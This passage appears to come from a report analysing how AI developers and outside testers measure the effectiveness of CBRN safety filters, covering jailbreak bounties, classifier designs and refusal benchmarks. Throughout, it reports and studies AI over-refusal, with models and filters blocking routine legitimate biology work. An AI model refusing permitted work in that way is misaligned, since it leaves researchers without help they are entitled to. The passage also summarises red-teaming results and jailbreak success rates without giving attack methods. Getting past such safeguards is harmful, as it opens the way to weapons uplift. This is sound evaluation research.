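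In the paper's comparison of the layers on a sample of prompts from the bounty, the filters reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

### The public challenge

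For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a chemical weapons filter guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions. No one did so in the first five days, but four participants succeeded over the next two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The 339 include only people who got past the first question, so a success rate of four out of 339 leaves out everyone who failed that question. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, each of the four who passed every question needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The last question took them at least three more hours, even after they had passed the other seven.

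Answers from successful jailbreaks were also less detailed than the unguarded model's. Their average marks on the eight questions add up to 38.7, or 69% of the unguarded model's total of about 56. However, participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so a patient attacker might have got more detail.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged during the challenge. Normally it would investigate users who repeatedly triggered the filter and fix the weaknesses those users found. But participants had only seven days, a limit that a real attacker wouldn't face.

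### Tests before the release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic warned that these results didn't guarantee the robustness of the filter it deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic was aiming for fewer false alarms. It ran new automated tests on a release candidate, with these results:

| Test set | Share blocked |
| --- | --- |
| WMDP, public questions related to weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
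| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Prompts and answers from Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning | 100% |
| 10,000 jailbreak prompts based on 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier bounty testing | 98.3% |

WMDP and VCT leave out the most hazardous questions, and Anthropic didn't intend to block everything in them, so the first two figures don't imply miss rates of 35% and 28%. The last figure is more useful because Anthropic ran the older, heavily tested filter on the same attacks, and that filter blocked 93.1% of them. The new filter missed about a quarter as many as the older one. The August 2026 post on Fable's filter lacked this kind of side-by-side comparison.

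The test behind the 99.7% figure used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Opus 4, so it couldn't measure how well the filter would recognize harmful answers written in the newer model's style. This limitation matters when a developer reuses a filter with a new model.

The safeguards report also shows how much a false alarm rate depends on who is asking. After Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of reported jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

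### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic developed the system it described in January 2026 in response to the cost and weaknesses of its first filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the earlier version was vulnerable to some attacks because it judged requests and answers separately. The new version therefore uses the probe and exchange classifier described earlier.

Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange. If an answer begins with harmless background and becomes harmful later, simple training would teach the probe to score the background as harmful too. Anthropic instead gives most weight to the points where the probe's scores are highest, so the harmless opening has little effect. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from triggering a flag.

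The probe takes very little compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates about 377,000 extra operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier. In Anthropic's final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. That stage averages the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the classifier's, weighted at 45%, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

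Anthropic compared four systems in bounty tests that used eight CBRN questions. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals in production | Computation, relative to earlier version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
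| Earlier version (separate input and output classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system (two stages, with a probe) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier version had been universal. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The system uses about a fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier needs.

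The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker. At the earlier version's rate, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, that chance is almost 50%, so the test barely distinguishes that system from the final one. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier version's rate. This is better evidence that judging the request and answer together helps, although the campaigns differed in their questions and rewards. The later campaigns offered up to $35,000 and gave participants more help, which would tend to make the newer systems look worse.

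Anthropic's claim of 87% fewer refusals is based on comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025, which came from a different filter and a small sample. Compared with the earlier version in the table, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, the drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the filter flagged during a month-long trial, and is close to a false alarm rate only if nearly all of that traffic was harmless.

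### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 95% target for the topic classifier in ChatGPT agent measures something different from Anthropic's 95%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a first stage that looks for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's classifier only has to recognize that content concerns biology, so OpenAI's figure doesn't show what share of harmful answers the whole monitor stops. If the topic classifier passed 95% of harmful answers to the second stage, and the second stage recognized a hypothetical 90% of those, the monitor would stop 85.5%. The topic classifier's rate for harmful answers could also differ from 95%, because they might be easier or harder to recognize as biology than the average text.

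OpenAI's main jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra left out the deployed filters, but the same methods would be useful for testing them. An automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training wrote half of the prompts in the fixed tests, which helps to show whether the model can resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Other attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt within a set budget. This test reflects a persistent attacker better than an average over single prompts does.

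OpenAI also notes that its fixed tests put older models at a disadvantage, since it designed the prompts to defeat them. Likewise, a new filter will usually beat an old one on attacks chosen because they worked against the old one, even if it has new weaknesses.

Google DeepMind has published tests of probes similar to Anthropic's, but for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes a user's prompt. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed against cyber misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues expect many of the findings to apply in other areas, but their main tests give no miss rate for biology. That rate would be useful because Google has said that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, provides some uplift in CBRN domains.

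The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team got better results by using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest, about 8% of cases, to Flash. The uncertainties in these results were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team redesigned them, so a filter tested on short questions may fail in a product that accepts whole documents.

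Kramár and colleagues measured performance with a weighted average of false alarm and miss rates across several kinds of harmless and harmful prompts, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They set the threshold on one collection of prompts and measured the error on another, which avoids tuning the filter to its own test. But very different filters can get the same combined score, and a company worried about weapons would need to know which one it had. For example, if a false alarm rate counts ten times as much as a miss rate, a filter with 0.1% false alarms and 20% misses would get the same score as one with 1% false alarms and 11% misses.

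The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. They cite other work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible.

### Ten harmful requests in ten million

The published false alarm rates can now replace the invented ones in the earlier example of rare harmful requests. Suppose people send 10 million requests, of which 10 are harmful. If the 0.38 points from 2025 are the false alarm rate and the filter catches 95% of harmful requests, the sum is:

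- harmless requests: 10,000,000 − 10 = 9,999,990
- harmless requests blocked: 9,999,990 × 0.38% ≈ 38,000
- harmful requests blocked: 10 × 95% = 9.5 on average
- harmful share of all blocks: 9.5 / 38,009.5, or about 1 in 4,000

At the 0.05% rate reported for the newer system, the filter would block about 5,000 harmless requests, and roughly one in 500 blocked requests would be harmful. At 1.74%, it would block about 174,000 harmless requests. The figure of 10 harmful requests is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real number. The companies may not know it either, because they can count only the harmful requests they recognize.

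Having people review everything the filter blocks would take a lot of time. At two minutes each, 38,000 conversations would take one person nearly 1,270 hours, or about 32 working weeks. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1% of the harmless conversations to be dangerous, they would falsely accuse 380 users while looking for the nine or ten who were guilty.

Reviewing accounts instead of single requests helps, especially if an attacker needs dozens of answers. With a 0.38% false alarm rate, a harmless user who sends 50 requests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of three or more blocks if the false alarms are independent. A microbiologist's won't be, because the same legitimate work will keep setting off the filter. Reviewers therefore need to know something about the user as well as the number of blocks, and one benefit of vetting scientists in advance is that it provides this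 information.

The calculation also shows why a count of blocked requests is poor evidence of success. A company that announced 38,000 blocked weapons requests might have stopped ten attackers or none. If all 10 million requests were harmless, the expected number of blocks would still be 38,000, and chance alone could easily move it by a few hundred in either direction. A worse filter could produce a higher count by blocking more harmless requests. The count is informative only if someone checks a random sample of the blocked requests and reports how many were harmful.

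### How the developer shapes the result

The company that runs a bounty chooses the questions, testers, rewards and end date, and decides what counts as a success. These choices can make the result misleading even if the company makes them all in good faith.

Results in the first bounty depended heavily on the question. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. The same filter would have looked much stronger in a test made up of questions like the hardest one. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, but outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has done so if the questions are too dangerous to publish.

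The reported result of the public challenge depended on its end date. If Anthropic had planned it for five days instead of seven, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to answer all eight questions, even though the filter would have been just as vulnerable.

The choice of testers also mattered for the two-stage system without a probe. Bounty participants found no jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This is a good reason to supplement bounties with tests by independent groups and government institutes, which have examined some of Anthropic's systems.

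Even honest testers can have difficulty deciding what counts as a successful jailbreak. The first bounty produced an apparent universal jailbreak, which Anthropic excluded because it resulted from an error in how the company had deployed the filter. That was reasonable for a study of the classifier, but a real attacker could exploit a fault in either the classifier or the software around it. Anthropic later said it recognizes jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. The marking scheme can also give credit for long, technical answers of little practical use, so some recorded successes may be less serious than they look.

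Even a well-designed bounty measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not how many harmful requests get through. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives a plausible upper limit of one per 1,000 hours of similar effort, equivalent to a hundred people working ten hours each. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that, and an hour of an expert's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a beginner's. The limit also doesn't apply to someone who gets a jailbreak from the person who found it, since using a copied attack may take only minutes.

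A clean record therefore sets a lower bound on how hard a filter is to bypass, but doesn't show how often the filter misses harmful content. Anthropic's automated tests and xAI's test of the Grok 4.1 filter do measure this.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. To illustrate this, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's score of six out of ten, and otherwise gets only partial information. If partial information were useless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the steps may not be independent, and an attacker could retry a failed question or find the answer elsewhere. The argument is a good reason to value a partly effective filter, but not a reliable estimate of the remaining risk.

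Developers' tests also have strengths. Anthropic can let people ask dangerous questions legally and can fix the flaws they find. Its favourable results are more credible because it also published unfavourable ones, including the 44% refusal rate, the failures in the public challenge and the four universal jailbreaks in the earlier version.

### Evidence from live use

Anthropic has run a bounty programme on its deployed filters since it released Claude Opus 4. It moved participants there from an earlier programme in May 2025 and also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums. The programme gives researchers a central channel for reporting and tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks. In 2025 it paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A skilled person who took 50 hours to find one would earn up to $520 an hour, but might earn more by selling it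 secretly. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks for sale.

A bounty on a live system is better evidence than a test of a prototype because it tests the filter that users encounter. But a month with few or no reports could mean that the filter is strong, that few people are trying, or that those who succeed aren't reporting it. To interpret the number of reports, outsiders would also need to know how many people took part and how long they spent.

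In 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available in live use on no more than one day in every five to ten, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. Outsiders could check this forecast against a list of the dates when each jailbreak became public and when Anthropic fixed it, without any technical details.

Account bans are harder to interpret. A ban means that a reviewer or an automated system judged someone's behaviour dangerous, but the person may have been a novelist, a curious student or an unregistered red-teamer. A rise in bans could mean more attackers, better detection or a lower standard of proof. Misuse reports describe real cases, but only the ones the company discovered.

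The eleven months when the filters were off on Anthropic's feedback platforms provide an unplanned test of how common harmful requests are. At the rate assumed above, 1 in a million, about 133 of the 133 million exchanges would have been harmful. Anthropic's search found no clearly concerning misuse. This is some evidence that such requests are rare among contractors, though the search could have missed some and the public may behave differently.

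Nobody can directly observe the harm a filter prevents. When it blocks a request, nobody learns whether the user would have understood the answer, obtained the materials and carried out an attack, or whether another source would have helped instead. Comparing years with and without filters doesn't solve the problem because attacks are so rare. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack were 1 in 1,000 without filters and 1 in 10,000 with them. Ten years without an attack would be 99% likely in the first case and 99.9% likely in the second, so they would provide almost no evidence about whether the filters worked.

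Developers can measure whether their systems detect known attackers. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers, which act as a layer behind the filter, on traffic from the bounty participants, whom it already knows are trying to break the filter. The share of participants who broke the filter and were caught by monitoring would give a detection rate for that layer, at least against people who have no reason to hide.

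## Tests by outsiders through public products

Outside testers can send requests to a product and record the replies, as any customer can. This tests the product as people use it, with every layer in place, and the developer doesn't choose the questions. But testers see only the replies, and a refusal can look much the same whichever layer produced it.

### One refusal, several possible causes

The attribution problem is that an unhelpful response can have several causes, which makes it hard for outsiders to say anything about the deployed filter in particular. When a tester sends a hazardous biology question and gets no useful answer, the model may never have learned the answer, or its refusal training or system prompt may have led it to decline. An input filter may have blocked the question, or an output filter may have blocked the answer. If the tester reached the model through another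 company's cloud service, that company may also run its own filter.

One experiment would largely solve it. The tester would send the same 100 harmful requests to five versions of the product, starting with no safeguards and adding one layer at a time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the product | Useful answers to 100 harmful requests | Stopped by the added layer |
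| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 90 | (the model couldn't answer 10) |
| Refusal training added | 40 | 50 |
| System prompt added | 35 | 5 |
| Input filter added | 8 | 27 |
| Output filter added | 3 | 5 |

The order of the layers affects how many stopped requests are counted for each one. The output filter stops only 5 requests here because few were left, but it might have stopped 80 on its own, so a thorough tester would also try each layer separately. Outsiders usually can't isolate the layers, because developers sell only the finished product. They can measure only the last row, so they learn that 97 requests failed but not why.

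Outside testers have some clues about whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. When a provider's filter blocks a request, the programming interface (API) often returns a special code or a standard message, whereas a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to separate the two. In its tests, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%.

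The blocked 40% of tasks never reached GPT-5.5, so its refusal rate without a filter could be anywhere from 4%, if it had done all of them, to 44%, if it had refused them all. The filter may therefore have kept users from completing 40% of their tasks or made no difference. Outsiders also can't tell from the code which filter blocked a task, since blocks by input filters, output filters and activation probes all look the same to them, according to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*.

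An outsider with API access can also vary the system prompt. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four alternative wordings of it. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A filter that ignores the system prompt would explain the small change for Claude, but very firm refusal training might too. Weidener and colleagues therefore say they measured the "access path", meaning everything between the user and the answer, rather than the model alone.

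Their results may also be evidence that Anthropic used the same filter on more than one model. In May 2026, they sent 141 protein-design prompts five times each to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in only 6 of 703 matched trials. Two separate models would probably disagree more often, especially since the testers used a setting that adds randomness to the answers. A shared input filter would explain the agreement. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 answered, and answered in only one where Opus 4.6 refused. Anthropic may have given Opus 4.7 a stricter filter, or the model itself may have been more likely to refuse.

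Google seems to have accidentally allowed part of the ideal experiment, a comparison of the same model with and without a filter. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and retested four of them on 2 July. In the first run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of hazardous prompts, and none of the refusals came from the API. In July, the refusal rate was 73.5%, and nearly all the refusals came from the API. Google had apparently switched on a filter. If the model hadn't changed, the filter was blocking roughly 73% of hazardous prompts but had raised the total refusal rate by only 28 percentage points, because the model would have refused many of them anyway.

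### BioSecBench-Refusal

LatchBio, a San Francisco company, built the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark with American Wetware, a Boston company. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain words that might trigger a filter. For example, one resembles work on antivenoms and so mentions a toxin. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional and look like ordinary research, but each contains a hazard that becomes clear only through analysis. The benchmark tests agents, so each model works inside a harness, which is software that lets it open files and run programs.

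Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each task three times. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). They therefore differed mainly in how strict they were, not in how well they told the two kinds apart. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted mostly to the wording of the requests.

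LatchBio tested xAI's Grok 4.6 later, and xAI published the scores on 1 September. The table compares them with the earlier results.

| System | Red-team tasks refused | Routine tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% | up to 35.2% (completed 64.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | about 13% | 44% |
| Range across the 16 earlier combinations | 1% to 62% | 7% to 74% |

Claude Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds, red-team and routine. One of the earlier combinations refused slightly more red-team tasks than Grok 4.6 but completed far fewer routine ones. Grok 4.6 was the only model LatchBio had tested that scored above 50% on both refusing red-team tasks and completing routine ones.

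Refusing more than half of hazardous tasks and completing more than half of routine ones is a weak result, because a system that refused tasks at random half the time would score about 50% on both. Grok 4.6 refused 59% of the hazardous tasks and failed to complete 35% of the routine ones. The gap of 24 points shows some ability to tell the two apart, but the model still carried out about two in five hazardous tasks. The 50% threshold is also a poor way to compare systems. One that refused 45% of hazardous tasks and completed 95% of routine ones would miss the threshold despite a larger gap of 40 points.

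LatchBio combines the two scores into a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low. A system that refuses everything completes no routine work, so it scores zero. Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1% across harnesses, compared with 50% for the coin. The results are quite uncertain because 46 tasks is a small sample. If each task counts as one observation, Grok's true refusal rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 45% to 73%.

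In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology requests. This is compatible with LatchBio's result because the tests measure different abilities, and a system could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. xAI's figure concerns requests for restricted knowledge, where the danger should be fairly plain from the request. In LatchBio's red-team tasks, the system has to discover the danger, which may not appear until an agent has done several steps of apparently ordinary work. The 100% is therefore weak evidence that Grok 4.6 would refuse a skilled attacker who presents a harmful project as research, and LatchBio's 59.2% doesn't mean that the model answers two in five plain requests for a weapon.

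LatchBio attributes Grok 4.6's refusals mainly to the model itself, so neither figure measures xAI's filter. It found that other developers' products relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Grok 4.6's success is therefore some evidence in favor of having the model examine the task before deciding, but it is almost no evidence about the filters xAI has carried over from earlier models.

The earlier study only weakly supports relying on the model's own reasoning. In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge whether someone should accept each task, rather than to do it. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. But in one harness GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 20% of routine tasks on its own judgment, compared with 4% when it had to do the work. The researchers call these results preliminary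 because filters blocked so many tasks beforehand.

The benchmark may understate refusal rates, because about 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted these as not blocked. They also stress that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe. A developer might refuse some of them on purpose, under a policy like OpenAI's for dual-use biology.

LatchBio has a commercial interest in this field because the companies it ranks are potential clients. It offers audits, red-teaming and automated customer checks, and names frontier AI labs among the customers for those checks. xAI announced the Grok 4.6 result on the day LatchBio published it. Neither company says in its announcement whether xAI paid for the test or had seen the tasks beforehand. American Wetware has a different interest, because its staff do the kind of work that filters interrupt. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking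 Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". It would be useful for someone without these interests to repeat the test, although the interests don't make the results wrong.

### Six open filters on their own

LatchBio avoided the attribution problem in another test by using filters that anyone can download. With no model behind the filter, any block must come from the filter itself. The company took 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from its benchmark, ran each of six filters three times on every task, and used the majority verdict. It gives both rates for four of them:

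| Filter | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks blocked | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 28% | −4 points |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 9% | 12% | −3 points |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), strictest setting | 24% | over 50% | below −26 points |

A filter that blocked tasks at random would block about the same share of both kinds, so the difference between the two shares would be about zero. Only Llama Guard 4 did clearly better than that, and it blocked more than half of the routine tasks. The other two filters, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, blocked 14 and 11 of the 40 routine tasks, respectively.

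Even Llama Guard's success may be partly luck. Its category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and only 3 times on hazardous tasks, and when it did catch a hazardous task, it usually flagged it under an unrelated category. Its developers would have trouble using such results to improve the filter, because they wouldn't know what it had recognized.

Shieldstral gives a continuous score, so LatchBio could try every possible threshold. None worked, because Shieldstral tended to rate routine tasks as more dangerous than hazardous ones. The average score was 0.005 for hazardous tasks and 0.072 for routine ones. In a random pair of one hazardous and one routine task, the hazardous one scored higher only 41% of the time.

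OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. That reasoning usually addressed whether the task was dual use, as LatchBio's instructions required, but in 84% of trials with hazardous tasks it concluded that the task was harmless.

LatchBio also reports overall accuracy, which is misleading here because a filter that blocked nothing would get all 40 routine tasks right and score 55%, close to Llama Guard's 58%. The post gives Nemotron's accuracy as roughly 28%, but the rates it reports for Nemotron imply about 38 correct verdicts out of 73, or 52%. The catch and block rates are more informative but still rough. With only 33 hazardous tasks, Llama Guard's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 13% to 41%.

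The test was hard for these filters. Each had to judge a prompt in a single turn, without tools, after LatchBio had pasted long stretches of scientific data into it. WildGuard sometimes responded to such data with repetitive nonsense instead of a verdict. The tasks also differed from those used to train several of the filters. Only Llama Guard 4's list of categories explicitly mentions biological weapons, and only Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard could take LatchBio's instructions about biosecurity. The test didn't include plain requests for weapons help, on which all six might do much better. The post's title, which says that open classifiers don't stop "AI bioweapon generation", therefore claims more than the test established.

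As LatchBio says, the results also don't apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, whose deployed filters are different classifiers and can use more than the prompt. The results matter most for companies that build products on open-weight models and add a downloaded filter as their main protection.

### How much legitimate biology gets blocked

Anthropic reported that its newer classifier system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Biologists may find that figure hard to believe, since outsiders often measure rates hundreds of times higher on biology prompts.

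The clearest comparison comes from RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues, who work at a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote their prompts in sets of three. Each set asks for the same protein-design task on three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The prompts within a set are otherwise nearly the same, so a difference in refusals should reflect how dangerous the target seems. Some results from the 19 models were:

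| Model | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, most dangerous targets | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |

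The first column of figures is close to a false alarm rate, because hardly anyone would consider the human proteins dangerous. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of these prompts as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets, so in this test the extra strictness produced only false alarms.

Grok 4.20 has the largest difference in the last column (Youden's J), although six other models refused more prompts overall. A model scores higher on this measure if it refuses every prompt about the most dangerous targets, but those prompts describe legitimate research, and a developer that wanted to help vaccine researchers would reasonably answer some of them. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of those, so its low score in the table is due more to a permissive policy on research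 than to an inability to recognize danger.

Refusals also depended on the type of task. On human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. The safeguards seem to respond to how directly someone could use the result, even when the protein is harmless. A filter that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms wouldn't produce this pattern.

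These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 0.05% because very few users design proteins. If one request in 1,000 involved protein design and the filter blocked a third of those requests, they would add only 0.033 percentage points to the share of all traffic blocked. A filter can therefore block a very small share of a developer's overall traffic and still make the product unreliable for protein designers.

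Wrongful blocks are a bigger problem for agents, since one block can end a long job. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of steps, the chance of getting through a 20-step project without a block is 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming the blocks are independent. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

SecureBio's results are more reassuring. BioTIER has 144 prompts that a model should always answer, and most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them. The lowest rates were 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.7% for Opus 4.7, and their mistakes clustered around topics close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls excessive refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode".

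The disagreement is mostly about what counts as typical biology. BioTIER's harmless prompts are usually short and conceptual, like a student's question. RefusalBench asks for working designs, and BioSecBench-Refusal asks an agent to carry out an analysis. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of SecureBio's harmless prompts, refused 58% of the harmless design prompts in RefusalBench, and failed to get through 44% of LatchBio's routine tasks. This suggests that filters rarely hinder students but often hinder researchers, at least those without an exemption.

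Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. It refused 91.5% of harmless prompts in RefusalBench but less than 30% of SecureBio's hazardous ones. The different prompts may account for part of this. Weidener and colleagues also reached some models through intermediaries, and a filter at an intermediary or a different setting could have changed the result. The attribution problem therefore extends to which company was responsible for the refusals.

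All these results date from the spring and summer of 2026, and none covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. Anthropic's own figures suggest that its filter for Fable has become much less intrusive since August, but outsiders haven't published a comparable before-and-after test.

### Refusing dangerous questions

SecureBio's other 398 prompts are requests for information that a model shouldn't give the general public. Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. No open-weight model refused more than half. The most permissive model gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398, so one company's strict filter provides limited protection if an attacker can use another company's model instead. How much protection it provides depends on whether the permissive models are as capable, which these scores don't measure. Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model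 supplied the kind of information requested, not whether the information was correct or useful.

An average refusal rate can also hide a serious gap. A single topic, which SecureBio doesn't identify, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. If a developer published only an overall refusal rate of 95%, readers couldn't tell that so many of the failures were on one topic.

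Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, took a different approach to scoring in *FORTRESS* (2025). It wrote 500 harmful prompts on CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence, and crime, each with a harmless counterpart. Instead of recording only whether a model refused, graders answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, so an answer that gives away a little counts for less than one that gives away everything. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, the company's summary, lists these results, where lower is better on both measures:

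| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Excessive refusal score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

OpenAI's o1 had only a slightly higher risk score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts, so the two kinds of error don't trade off at a fixed rate. These scores are averages across all three subjects, and the models are now old. Like a refusal rate, a low risk score doesn't show which layer is responsible.

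RAND, an American research institute, has concentrated on what models know. Its 2025 benchmarking covered biological and chemical knowledge and, as Marshall and colleagues summarize it, found that leading models had substantial expertise that could serve hostile as well as peaceful ends. This helps with part of the attribution problem, because a model that shows advanced knowledge of a field is less likely to be refusing questions there out of ignorance. But a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge, because a filter can also lower the score by blocking some of the questions.

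Knowledge tests also become less useful over time. A later RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many benchmark tasks no longer provided useful information, while recent improvement was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. To learn what a filter is withholding, a tester therefore needs the difficult tasks, which are also the most sensitive to publish.

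Combining such results into a single grade has the same problems. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents CBRN scores for nine developers, with Anthropic highest at 85.7 and Mistral lowest at 9.4. The dashboard includes both direct requests for harmful help, where a refusal is good, and a test of hazardous knowledge, where a correct answer is bad. A developer could do well on the knowledge test by filtering its training data, by running a strict deployed filter or by building a weak model. A reader cannot tell from the score which of these explains a good result, and the difference would matter to someone choosing a model or writing a regulation.

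### What outsiders can't ask, publish or hold still

Developers' terms of use generally prohibit requests for weapons help and attempts to get around safeguards. An honest tester who sends hundreds of hazardous prompts looks much like an attacker and may lose their account. Testing can also change the results, because GPT-6 Astra is stricter with users OpenAI has flagged. If OpenAI flags a tester halfway through, the second half of the test would measure stricter safeguards than the first.

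These risks encourage outsiders to stick to fictional tasks and direct questions. Marshall and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, all of which a real attacker might use. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) fills part of the language gap with 1,235 harmful tasks in the style of FORTRESS, which testers can run in English or Korean. Developers' bounties remain the main source of evidence on jailbreaks because participants have permission to attack.

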